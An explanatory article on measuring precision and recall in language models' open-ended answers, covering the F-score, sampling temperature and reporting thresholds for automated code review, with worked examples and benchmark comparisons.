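# Cautious and repetitive answers from language models: precision, recall and exploration in open-ended tasks

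## What precision and recall mean for an open-ended answer

An open-ended task is a task with many valid answers. Listing the causes of a war is one, and so are reviewing a program for faults, writing a story and choosing what to research next. People bring such tasks to large language models, the systems behind assistants like ChatGPT, all the time. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, used a model to label 500 questions that people had put to ChatGPT, and 75% came out as having more than one valid answer. (The sample held only short questions in English, so the figure is a rough one.)

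A response to a task like this can be entirely correct and still leave out most of what it could have contained. Language models often respond this way, repeating safe, familiar statements within a response and across responses. In the same study, ten models each wrote about a well-known physicist 100 times in each of six formats. Together, their responses covered about 6% of the 1,077 people on Wikipedia's list of physicists. One model, Llama 4 Scout, chose Stephen Hawking for all 100 of its short articles. Hawking is a valid choice, so counting errors would not reveal this repetition.

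### Precision, recall and the F-score

Precision and recall are ratios from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Precision is the share of a model's output that is correct or valid. Recall, also called coverage, is the share of all valid items that appear in the output. Computing recall requires a list of the valid items, called the reference set, which is seldom complete. Kirsten and colleagues point out that Wikipedia gives 12 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, while the mathematical literature contains at least 200. A model that produced six of Wikipedia's proofs would have a recall of 50% against Wikipedia's list and at most 3% against the literature.

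Suppose a subject has 40 valid points. Answer A makes 12 correct statements, but four of them repeat earlier points, so it covers eight of the 40. Answer B makes 40 different statements, of which 28 are correct and 12 are wrong.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 12 | 40 |
| Correct statements | 12 | 28 |
| Different valid points | 8 | 28 |
| Precision | 100% | 70% |
| Recall | 20% | 70% |
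| F-score, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| F-score, β = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| F-score, β = 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Answer A's four repeats don't lower its precision, which is 100% whether we count all 12 statements or only the eight different ones. In an answer that contains errors, repeats can even raise precision. If B restated each of its 28 correct points once, 56 of its 68 statements would be correct, and its precision would rise from 70% to 82% without any new points. Counting only different statements prevents this, but it also ignores repetition, which then has to be measured separately.

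The last three rows of the table use the F-score, a single number that combines precision P and recall R:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The formula goes back to C. J. van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Evaluation* (1979) and is meant for a user who attaches β (beta) times as much importance to recall as to precision. With β = 1, it becomes the harmonic mean of the two, known as F1. An ordinary average would be too easy to exploit, because a search engine can reach a recall of 100% by returning every document. In an example from another textbook chapter, *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009), one document in 10,000 is relevant, and returning them all gives an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 0.02%.

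B scores higher than A under F1 and also at β = 0.5, which already favours precision. A scores higher at β = 0.25. B's score is the same at every β because its precision and recall are equal. The two answers tie at a β of about 0.35, so a user has to care nearly three times as much about precision as about recall before the short, safe answer is the better one. Some users do care that much about precision. *Evaluation in information retrieval* contrasts people browsing the web, who want a first page of good results and have no interest in seeing every relevant document, with paralegals and intelligence analysts, who want every relevant document and will accept many irrelevant ones to get them.

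How much the F-score rewards a gain in recall relative to a gain in precision depends on their current values as well as on β. Differentiating the formula shows that an extra percentage point of either has the same effect only where recall equals β times precision. At answer A, whose recall is a fifth of its precision, a percentage point of recall moves F1 by 25 times as much as one of precision. Even with β = 0.25, the ratio there is about 1.6. The F-score is especially sensitive to whichever quantity is low, which is a reason to report precision and recall separately next to it. It also treats all 40 points as equally valuable and all 12 errors as equally bad, and in most real tasks neither is true.

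### The operating point

A single model could have written both answers. Suppose it has a long list of candidate statements, some well supported and some guesses, and outputs every one above some threshold of confidence. A high threshold gives something like A, and a low one gives something like B. A system's operating point is the precision and recall it achieves with a given set of instructions and a given threshold. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along a curve.

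Low recall can therefore come from ignorance or from reticence, and the two need different remedies. The distinction dates back at least to 1967, when Swets, a researcher from signal detection theory quoted in *Evaluation*, wanted a measure of how well a search system tells wanted items from unwanted ones, whatever its "relative willingness" to emit items. Better knowledge or judgement lifts the whole curve, while a new instruction or threshold only moves the system along it.

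The curve usually slopes downwards, and *The Relationship between Recall and Precision* (Buckland and Gey, 1994) explains why. Precision is a running average over everything the system has returned so far, so it drops whenever the newest items are worse than that average. A system that consistently does better than chance finds a disproportionate share of the good items early and has poorer ones left for later. If B consists of A's eight correct points and 32 further statements, of which 20 (62.5%) are correct, precision falls from 100% to 70%. Precision holds only when the added items are at least as good as the ones before them. A language model that stops after eight points when it has another dozen that are equally well founded can therefore add the dozen without lowering precision.

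### Sampling, temperature and post-training

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and starts again. The temperature setting, T, adjusts the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 turns the 0.8 into 0.94 and a temperature of 2 turns it into 0.67. Raising the temperature thus gives unlikely tokens a better chance, but the effect is small when the model is nearly certain. A token at 99% with a single rival still gets about 96% at a temperature of 1.5. This may be why Kirsten and colleagues saw so little change when they ran Gemini 3 Flash at temperatures of 0.5,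 1 and 1.5. In their sample stories about a chemist, the title and the prose changed with the temperature, but the chemist was Antoine Lavoisier both times.

The probabilities come from two stages of training. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, over trillions of tokens, so it may continue a question with an answer, more questions or computer code. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using examples of good responses, comparisons in which people prefer one response to another, and reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high score. Variety is rarely a goal, and post-training often makes a model's answers more alike. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten samples per question fell into 9.3 clusters on average for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 3.6 for the assistant version. Not all of the lost variety was worth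 having, since *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) found that incorrect attempts account for much of the diversity of base models.

### Three levels

So far the 40 points have been statements within one answer. The same balance applies across repeated answers to one prompt, where recall depends on how many different valid points, people or plots turn up over ten or a hundred tries. It also applies to an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and seeing their results. An agent chooses which file to open, which hypothesis to test or which experiment to run next. Its recall over a run is the share of the worthwhile options that it tries, and its precision is the share of its tries that were worth making. Exploration means trying options of uncertain value to learn about them, instead of repeating what has worked.

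A score at one level does not determine the score at another. Suppose two models both produce answers like A, with eight of the 40 points each time. One returns the same eight points on every try, so its combined recall after ten tries is still 20%. The other draws a fresh random eight each time, and after ten tries it will have covered about 36 of the 40 points on average, or 89%. Someone who grades the answers singly or asks only once will see no difference between the models, but the difference will be noticeable across a thousand students who each ask once and hand in an essay.

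The way models sample explains much of the gap between levels. Within one answer or conversation, the model computes each new token from all the text before it, including the points already made, so it can avoid repeating them. Separate samples all start from the same prompt and the same probabilities, so the most likely answer keeps recurring. In the tests by Kirsten and colleagues, ten separate samples contained 2.9 different valid names on average, while one conversation in which the user kept asking for a different person reached 8.2 names in ten turns. The models and the opening prompts were the same in both conditions. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, found the same pattern with a fixed budget. Requesting several candidates in one pass, or one after another with the earlier ones in view, gave more diverse responses than independent sampling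 did, at comparable quality.

Post-training can make a model's answers more alike while making each one broader. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) gave 434 short questions on controversial topics to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and sampled five responses to each. The average word overlap between samples, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.17 for the base version to 0.36 for the chat version. The chat responses were also about eleven times as long. The base model mostly took one side, yes or no, while the chat model mostly set out both. On a second set of questions, they looked for content in the base model's responses that the chat response lacked, and what they found tended to be of low quality. The numbers call for some caution because GPT-4 judged quality and coverage, and long texts may share more common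 words whatever their topic. But the difference between one-sided and two-sided answers does not depend on word overlap, and it also suggests that the chat model's answers were more alike and individually broader.

The title of that paper borrows two terms from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model is Overton-pluralistic if it outputs the whole spectrum of reasonable responses, which it can do in a single response that combines them. It is distributionally pluralistic if its answers, over many samples, match the spread of answers in a target population. Matching a population differs from covering a subject. If nine in ten people asked to name a physicist would say Einstein, a model that says Einstein nine times in ten matches them exactly but tells the user little about other physicists.

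Precision and recall also have a looser sense when applied to many answers together. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, converted thousands of texts from a model and thousands of reference texts into points in an abstract space, then compared the two sets. Precision here is the share of the model's texts that fall in the region occupied by the reference texts, and recall is the share of the reference texts that fall in the region occupied by the model's. Chat models had higher precision and lower recall than their base versions. This agrees with the other findings, but the method does not check whether any statement is true, and its figures cannot replace a count of valid points.

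Switching to another model is a less reliable way to get more varied answers than it may seem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew 50 responses per query from each model and found heavy repetition within single models. It also found that models of different sizes and families produce very similar output, sometimes including the same phrases.

An agent's run mixes these conditions. The agent makes each choice with a record of its earlier ones, so it could avoid repeating itself, as a model in one conversation does. But the record also shows what has worked, which encourages the agent to do it again. An agent might write a plan that lists 28 of 40 promising directions, then use all ten of its experiments to test variants of one of them. The plan would have high recall, but the run would have very low recall because it tested only one direction.

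### When models say too much

Language models are often cautious, but not always. They also invent facts, and when they review code or documents they can report problems that do not exist. Kirsten and colleagues found both behaviours in one experiment. They asked each model 100 times to name a new person, each time excluding the people it had already named. Gemini 3 Flash produced 88 different valid names on average. Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, produced 26; graders rejected 71% of its names, and it had once given Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher. Yet in ten ordinary samples, with no request for variety, Qwen 2.5 had given the most distinct valid names of the ten models, about 4.0, and Gemini 3 Flash the fewest, about 1.9. Telling Gemini 3 Flash to say more would bring out a lot of knowledge it had not used, while telling Qwen 2.5 to do so would mostly produce errors.

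## Deciding how sure a model should be before it reports something

How sure a model should be before it reports something depends on how much a correct statement helps and how much a wrong one harms. For most open-ended tasks nobody can estimate either amount, but automated code review is an exception. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a pull request, and a reviewer, human or model, checks it for faults before it becomes part of the program. There may be many faults or none. A team can estimate how much time each kind of error wastes, such as hours repairing a fault the reviewer missed or minutes looking for one that never existed.

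### A threshold from costs

OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of its Codex coding models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give the rule they use to value a finding. Write p for the probability that the finding is correct, S for the cost it saves if it is, V for the cost of having a person check it, and F for the further cost of a false alarm. Then

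value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

V has no probability attached because somebody has to check the finding whether or not it is right. Reporting pays when the value is above zero. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p × (S + F) > V + F, so the model should report a finding when

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose that a correct finding saves 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5 in distraction. The reviewer should then report a possible fault if the chance that it is real is above 15/65, or about 0.23, which means reporting some faults that are probably not real. If the fault would take 600 minutes to repair later, the threshold drops to 15/605, or about 0.025. Forty findings at that threshold contain one real fault on average, which saves 600 minutes. Checking all forty takes 400 minutes and the 39 false alarms waste another 195, for a total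 of 595.

A single instruction about confidence therefore can't be right for a whole pull request, because the faults in it differ in how much harm they would do. If S is smaller than V, the threshold is above 1, so the finding is not worth reporting at any level of confidence. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook, where the finding would be correct but would still waste the reader's time.

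The threshold is the lowest probability at which the model reports a finding, while precision is an average over all the findings it reports. If the candidates' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model reports everything above 0.23, about 62% of its findings will be correct. A team that aimed for 23% precision would set the threshold much too low, because at that precision the correct findings save only as much time as the team spends reviewing all the findings.

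A benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers imposes a threshold of the same form, but its penalty is fixed and known. In a working team, F probably rises with the number of false alarms, because people stop reading. It is also hard to estimate p, because the confidence a model states when asked may not be reliable. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) had models audit simulations of trading strategies, some flawed and some clean. Average stated confidence lay between 0.91 and 0.95 in all four reviewer roles, although some roles flagged more clean items than others. A cut-off at 0.23 would remove very few of these findings. A team can get a better estimate from its past findings by grouping them by stated confidence and counting how many in each group turned out to be real.

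### The case for precision first

Trębacz and colleagues chose to give up some recall. They argue that defences often fail because they are impractical, and that users will bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. Once developers switch a tool off, its recall is zero, whatever it scored on a benchmark. F in the formula should be more than five minutes, because a false alarm also makes the developer less likely to read the next finding. If F is 60 minutes instead of 5, the threshold for a 60-minute fault rises from 0.23 to 0.58.

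Evaluation can hide this problem. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, an earlier OpenAI reviewer. Contractors rated critiques of code on several scales, including whether a critique caught a particular bug and whether it was comprehensive. These two scales behaved like recall, and a model could usually raise both by writing a long critique that covered many points. Detecting the invented bugs and nitpicks in such critiques required a separate scale.

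Letting the later reviewer read the whole code repository and run programs improved both precision and recall. The developers then used prompts to adjust the balance between them. In the strictest prompt, they asked the model to report only serious faults it was sure of, and in the loosest, everything it could find. Looser prompts raised recall but lowered precision.

Developers do seem to act on the reviewer's comments. Inside OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of them. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% on human work. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. A code change is only a rough sign that a comment was correct, since an author may accept a harmless suggestion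 or ignore a real fault. These figures support the claim that the tool is precise enough to use, but they can't show that the threshold is in the best place because they don't count the faults the reviewer left out. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. That risk grows as the threshold rises, because at 0.58 a review with no comments may still omit several faults that the model gave about an even chance of being real.

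Training calls for a different threshold. When OpenAI trains a model to write code, automated checks grade the results, and Trębacz and colleagues want these checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if the checker is over-sensitive. No developer reads the output, so V is close to zero. With V at 0 and F at 1 minute, the threshold for a 60-minute fault would be under 0.02. The checker can also have extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the author intended. False alarms still do some harm in training, because a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may start to write overly cautious or stylised code. For these reasons, they treat checking during training and reviewing in deployment as separate tasks and advise against using one checker for both.

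### The case for recall first

A model should report items it is less sure of when missing one would do serious harm and a wrong one is easy to discard. A missed fault that silently destroys customers' data might take weeks to deal with, which puts the threshold for reporting it below one in a hundred. Somebody who asks for story ideas can reject a bad one in seconds, so V and F are almost zero and the model has little reason to hold anything back.

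A model prompted to put precision first may find many bugs that it doesn't report. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide for developers, says that Opus 4.8 had both higher recall and higher precision at finding bugs than earlier models in the company's internal tests. Yet a developer who put it into an existing review system might see recall fall. Review prompts often contain phrases such as "be conservative" or "don't nitpick", and Opus 4.8 may follow them more faithfully than its predecessors did. It may investigate the code just as thoroughly, identify the bugs, and then leave out the ones it judges to be below the stated bar. With this stricter threshold for reporting, precision usually rises, and measured recall can fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs.

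Anthropic gives no figures for this effect. *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the company's guide to a later model, repeats the warning in a milder form. There is little outside evidence, and it comes from a vendor. Flores and Vijay (2026), of the code-review company CodeRabbit, ran Opus 4.8 on 100 open-source pull requests and compared it with the company's usual mix of models. Critical findings fell from 35 to 29 and major ones from 119 to 81, and they suspect that conservative prompts were the cause. But minor findings and nitpicks roughly doubled, which is hard to reconcile with a model that was suppressing whatever it considered unimportant. They give no figures for the same model with a less conservative prompt, which would be the direct test. OpenAI's experiment with different guidelines does show that instructions can greatly change how a reviewer behaves, but it is still unclear how much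 of the drop in Opus 4.8's recall is due to instructions.

Low recall isn't always caused by reticence, either. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a project. Codex had the lowest recall, and 32% of its reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters. That might be reticence, or too little effort. But OpenCode and Claude wrote substantial reviews and still had a recall of only 3% to 4%. In one case, OpenCode praised a file's folder structure when a human reviewer had objected that the file referred to a folder that did not exist. Lowering the threshold for reporting problems would not have revealed this one, because OpenCode had judged the folder structure to be a strength.

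### Finding first, filtering second

Anthropic's remedy for Opus 4.8 is to split the work into two steps. The first prompt tells the model that its job is coverage, so it should report every issue it finds, including uncertain and minor ones, with a confidence level and an estimated severity for each. A second step then filters which issues reach the developer. Anthropic adds that the prompt can help even without a second step, though the reader then has to do the filtering.

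The values used earlier were 60 minutes for S, 10 for V and 5 for F. If the first step produces 100 candidates, of which 10 are real, sending all of them to developers would save 600 minutes but take 1,450, a net loss of 850. If a filter keeps nine of the ten real faults and nine of the 90 false ones, developers read 18 findings and save a net 315 minutes. A cautious model working in one step might report five faults, all real, for a net saving of 250 minutes. The difference is small here, but if S is 600 minutes, the filtered list saves a net 5,175 minutes and the cautious one 2,950.

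A filter helps only if it can tell real faults from false ones, and asking the same model again may not be enough. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested how well 12 models judge whether short hardware designs meet their specifications. For three of the models, taking the majority of five verdicts per design brought no improvement. All five verdicts were the same on 93% to 94% of the designs, so the models were repeating their mistakes. Reasoning before the verdict worked better. Three weaker models gained an average of 8 percentage points in accuracy when the output format put the reason first. An instruction to trace the code step by step brought no gain if the verdict still came first. It would probably also help to ask for evidence before a confidence level, though Mahmud did not test that.

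Another option is to give the filter different information. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code reviewer whose first stage can search the whole repository. The second stage receives only the changed lines and the proposed comments, and removes a comment only if those lines contradict it. A comment that relies on another file stays, because the first stage may have found good evidence for it. The second stage can't add comments, and if its output is unreadable, the system keeps every comment. This deliberately lenient design removes plainly false claims but keeps most doubtful ones, so it protects recall better than a filter that requires proof.

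A second step can add findings as well as remove errors if the model is allowed to rewrite its review. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. They compared a single attempt with having the model criticise and revise its own review. Revision raised the share of defects found for all four models, by 3 to 13 percentage points depending on the model and the judge scoring it. It also raised the share of comments the judges considered useful. This is consistent with Mahmud's result on voting, because a revision can follow up something the first attempt missed, while five separate votes only repeat the first attempt.

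*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes an Anthropic product that finds and filters bugs in separate steps. A team of agents searches for bugs in parallel, checks them to remove false positives, and ranks the rest by severity. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The second figure is the company's own and probably understates the error rate, because an engineer who ignores a bad comment may not bother to mark it. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, so filtering is cheap only compared with a developer's time or a serious fault.

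When a single pass has to both find and filter problems, Anthropic recommends giving the model a concrete threshold instead of words like "important". The prompt might ask for any bug that could cause wrong behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and exclude only style and naming issues. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's review product takes this approach by default, reporting bugs that would break production and leaving out formatting preferences and missing tests. Such a rule sets how serious a fault must be, but not how sure the model must be. The formula suggests stating both. For example, a prompt could ask the model to report a possible loss of data even at one chance in 40, but a wrong label only when it is nearly certain.

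Asking a model to look for problems can lead it to report problems that aren't there. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, open-ended audits of the code caught 35 of 48 flawed items and raised 45 needless discussions per 48 clean ones. With a narrower prompt, the models caught every flaw, but one of them, DeepSeek, still flagged 20.8% of the clean code. When the prompt made clear that an item might have no flaws, DeepSeek's false alarms on that set fell to zero, and it still caught every flaw. That instruction improved precision without lowering recall, so it's worth trying before changing any threshold.

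### Where current reviewers sit

Li and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of operating points. They ran several review tools on AACR-Bench, a set of 200 real pull requests with 1,505 review comments that experienced engineers had validated. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last two show the total value in hours, calculated by applying OpenAI's formula to their counts with V at 10 minutes and F at 5.

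| Tool and model | Comments | Precision | Recall | Value, S = 60 min | Value, S = 600 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 266 | 28% | 5% | +14 | +680 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 1,200 | 16% | 13% | −93 | +1,626 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5,980 | 7% | 29% | −1,024 | +2,891 |
| OpenCodeReview, GPT-5.5 | 728 | 32% | 16% | +72 | +2,178 |
| OpenCodeReview, Opus 4.8 | 465 | 38% | 12% | +74 | +1,658 |
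| OpenCodeReview, Opus 4.6 | 889 | 34% | 20% | +104 | +2,813 |

Codex made little more than one comment per pull request, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 made 30. That configuration wastes about a thousand hours of developers' time if a correct finding saves an hour, but it is the most valuable in the table if a finding saves ten hours. It overtakes OpenCodeReview with the same model once a finding saves about 565 minutes. F1 does not account for the time a finding saves, and it ranks Codex last among the three configurations of Codex and Claude Code, though Codex is the only one of them that saves developers time overall at an hour per finding.

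These values are rough. The benchmark counts a comment as wrong if it matches nothing on the list, and even a carefully checked list will lack some real faults, so true precision is probably higher. The calculation also assumes that developers would read all 30 comments without losing patience. Li and colleagues built OpenCodeReview themselves, and its advantage comes from the whole system, including its rules for choosing files and its search tools, not only from the filter.

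In Claude Code, the newer version of Claude Opus made a fifth as many comments as the older one, with twice the precision and less than half the recall. In OpenCodeReview, it also moved towards precision, but less sharply. These results fit Anthropic's account that the newer model takes instructions to be selective more literally, but they could also mean that it searched less thoroughly. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't record faults that a model found but did not report.

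Models given identical instructions also differ in how they balance precision and recall. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) gave the same prompt to Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku reported more, with 29% recall and 49% precision, compared with 25% and 56% for Sonnet. Haiku had the higher F1, but Sonnet scored higher when they gave severe faults more weight. Among the systems that Pereira and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini Code Assist was extremely cautious. The judges considered 78% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects, while the best systems found about a third.

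Two studies from November 2026 asked models for a verdict on a whole piece of code and found opposite tendencies. In Mahmud's tests of hardware designs, 11 of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. Some rejections were based on requirements the models had invented. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes to Django, a widely used web framework. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only two of the 35 correct changes but accepted 25 of the 55 wrong ones, even at high effort. If a rejection counts as a report, the model's precision was 94% and its recall was 55%.

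The prompts may explain part of the contrast. Mahmud asked whether a design met its specification, while Shen and colleagues told the model to fail a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. The material also differed. Every wrong change in the Django set had already passed a set of tests, so the obvious faults were gone. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the change got wrong, so some of the apparent misses may have been reasonable judgements.

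Extra effort helped Opus 5.5 catch more wrong changes without raising more false alarms, which a lower threshold can't do. It caught 18 wrong changes at low effort and 30 at high effort, with two false alarms at each level. The smaller Haiku 5.5 caught eight more wrong changes at medium effort than at low effort, but raised five more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues saw a different pattern in OpenAI's reviewer. It caught a large share of known serious faults on a small budget, and used the rest of its budget mostly to reduce false alarms. Their test contained only faults that people had already confirmed, and may have had fewer hard cases.

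A reviewer's precision also depends on how much of the code is faulty, which in benchmarks is often half. In Mahmud's balanced set, about 63% of the designs that GPT-4.1 rejected were faulty. If only one design in ten were faulty and the model's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be 16%, below the 23% needed to break even at an hour per finding. The precision of Claude Haiku 5.5, which rejected very few correct designs, would fall from 98% to 86%. A team should estimate its own fault rate before it uses a threshold from a benchmark.

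The time a report takes or saves also depends on what the model includes with it. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, compared a bare verdict with a verdict plus an explanation and a proposed fix, using six recent models and short Python and Java programs. Asking for the explanation and fix raised false rejections by 5.4 percentage points, or by 2.2 after Farrag corrected mislabelled programs. It made almost no difference to missed faults. For 100 programs of which 10 are faulty, the corrected figure means about two extra false alarms, and the model would also supply 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. With V at 10 and F at 5, the extra false alarms take up 30 minutes, so the fixes make up for them if each saves a little over three minutes. In a large program, each fix could save much more time but also take much longer to check.

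## Measuring how much of a subject an answer covers

Benchmarks for code review come with a list of known faults, so graders can measure recall by counting how many of them an answer finds. There is no such list for the causes of a war or the life of a scientist, so they have to build one. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) points out that most early methods for grading long factual answers measured only precision.

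### From an answer to a score

The first step is to split the answer into claims, short statements that can each be true or false on their own. A language model usually does the splitting, and it drops some claims and distorts others. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared three prompts for this step on passages of about three sentences. The most complete prompt missed an average of 0.06 claims per passage. The one they chose missed 0.25, but its claims were slightly more faithful to the text (4.69 against 4.58 out of 5). Someone measuring recall may prefer the more complete prompt, because a claim lost in the splitting looks like one the answer never made.

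The next step is to merge claims that have the same meaning. Wright and colleagues merge two claims only if each implies the other, because general measures of sentence similarity can give contradictory claims a high score. One common measure gives "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation a similarity of 0.94 out of 1. A model acting as judge rated the resulting groups more coherent than groups formed by similarity alone (4.17 against 3.48 out of 5). But the strict rule leaves more duplicates behind, which make an answer look broader than it is. About 14% of the leftover claims that the judge examined belonged in an existing group, compared with 0.4% under the looser rule.

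Counting the claims before and after merging also measures repetition within the answer. Answer A, the short and safe one, has 12 statements but eight different points, so its redundancy is 4/12, or 33%. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) instruct the model to minimize redundancy when it splits the answer. That suits a study of recall, but it removes most repeats before anyone can count them.

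The grader then checks each remaining claim against evidence, usually documents from a search. Jafari and colleagues label claims as supported, contradicted or not supported. In their tests, "not supported" was the most common label for every model. A true claim gets this label if the search returns no page confirming it, so precision measured this way tends to be too low.

Building the reference set is the hardest step. One shortcut is to set a target number of facts, equal to the median number of claims from a group of models. Jafari and colleagues object that the target then depends on the models under test. If all of them are brief, none will appear to have left anything out. They extract facts from retrieved documents instead, and other researchers use an encyclopedia's lists or an expert's bibliography. All these sources are incomplete, and they are most likely to include familiar items.

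Suppose that a reference set contains only the 20 most familiar of a subject's 40 valid points. Answer A's eight points are all familiar, so its recall doubles from 20% to 40%. Answer B, the long one, makes 40 statements, of which 28 are valid and 16 are in the reference set. Its recall rises from 70% to 80%, but if the grader treats everything outside the set as wrong, its precision falls from 70% to 40%. A then has a higher F1 than B (0.57 to 0.53), although B would lead by 0.70 to 0.33 if the set contained all 40 points. An incomplete reference set can therefore reward the safe answers that a recall score is supposed to expose. Checking claims against separate evidence restores B's precision to 70%, but A's recall remains at 40%, twice its true value.

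Since facts differ in importance, the grader may also weight them. Jafari and colleagues have a model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and, in their main setting, add them together. Then

weighted recall = total weight of the facts covered / total weight of all reference facts

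If eight of the 40 points get the top rating on both scales, each has a weight of 2. If the other 32 get a 2 on both scales, each has a weight of 0.5, and all the weights add up to 32. An answer that covers only the eight important points has a recall of 20% and a weighted recall of 50%. An answer that covers only eight minor points has the same recall but a weighted recall of 12.5%. The weights depend on the judge, though. If the judge and the model under test have learned to treat the same points as central, the judge may give more weight to familiar facts that the model would have given anyway.

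The last step is to count, and padding distorts the result. If Answer B added 40 true but trivial statements, its precision would rise from 70% to 85% while its recall stayed the same. Merging removes repeats but not trivia, so it helps to report how many claims the answer makes for each reference fact. A count also ignores structure. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that a flat list of yes-or-no checks can't express ordering or grouping. A history that included every event but put them in the wrong order could get full marks if no item concerned the order.

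Errors at any of these steps affect the final score, so it's worth testing the whole procedure on answers with known gaps. The simplest way is to delete some facts from a good answer and check whether its measured recall falls by the right amount.

### Long factual answers

Jafari and colleagues applied their version of the procedure to six models. They used 183 requests for biographies, 200 prompts from LongFact, a set of factual questions on 38 topics, and 200 from LongForm, a set of instructions derived from web documents. The results for LongFact were:

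| Model | Precision | Recall | Claims per reference fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% | 30.3% | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | 31.8% | 4.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.5% | 34.7% | 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.5% | 37.9% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.6% | 42.6% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 44.4% | 8.1 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in the last row, shows a trade-off between precision and recall. It made about 60 claims per answer and had the highest recall but the lowest precision. GPT-4o mini came within two percentage points of that recall with about 38 claims, and it had the highest precision. Among the other models, longer answers were not associated with lower precision.

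Gemini's extra length brought even less benefit on LongForm. It made more than twice as many claims per reference fact as GPT-4o mini, but its recall was only slightly higher (8.3% against 7.2%) and its precision was lower (24.5% against 33.4%). On biographies, Gemini had both the highest precision (14.1%) and the highest recall (10.9%), so there was no trade-off. These comparisons show that some models have more knowledge, or select facts better, than others that write at the same length. Because the comparisons are between different models, they can't show what would happen if one model wrote more or less.

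Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. That holds for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The very low recall on biographies, from 3% to 11%, also calls for some caution. The extractor of reference facts was told to look for new insights or something unusual and to avoid general statements, so an answer with the standard outline of a person's life could score badly against the resulting list. The lists were also short, averaging 7 to 11 facts, so one fact could change an answer's recall by 9 to 14 percentage points.

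Models covered the few most important facts better than the full set. When only the top fact counted, ranking facts by salience alone usually left the models' scores the same or higher, while ranking them by relevance alone often lowered the scores. The models seem to prioritize the most prominent fact about a subject, even where another fact would answer the question more directly.

### Lists of valid answers

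Some questions ask for one answer when many would be valid, such as which physicist to write about. Kirsten and colleagues define coverage for such questions as the share of all valid answers that a system gives. They call coverage narrow when the number of valid answers given falls below a task-dependent threshold τ. To measure coverage, they decide what counts as valid, choose a stand-in for the full set of valid answers, and sample the model repeatedly. The stand-in can be an existing list, but when the valid answers are unlimited, as with poems or proofs, it has to be a set of answer types.

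The 6% figure for physicists is 70 of the 1,077 people on Wikipedia's list. The same test with five other professions gave between 2% and 24%, but these percentages depend heavily on the length of the list. The models named 147 poets, more than twice the number of physicists, but that was still only 6% of a list of 2,499. They named 77 of 316 women philosophers (24%) and 121 of 4,983 composers (2%). They never named the film composers Hans Zimmer and John Williams.

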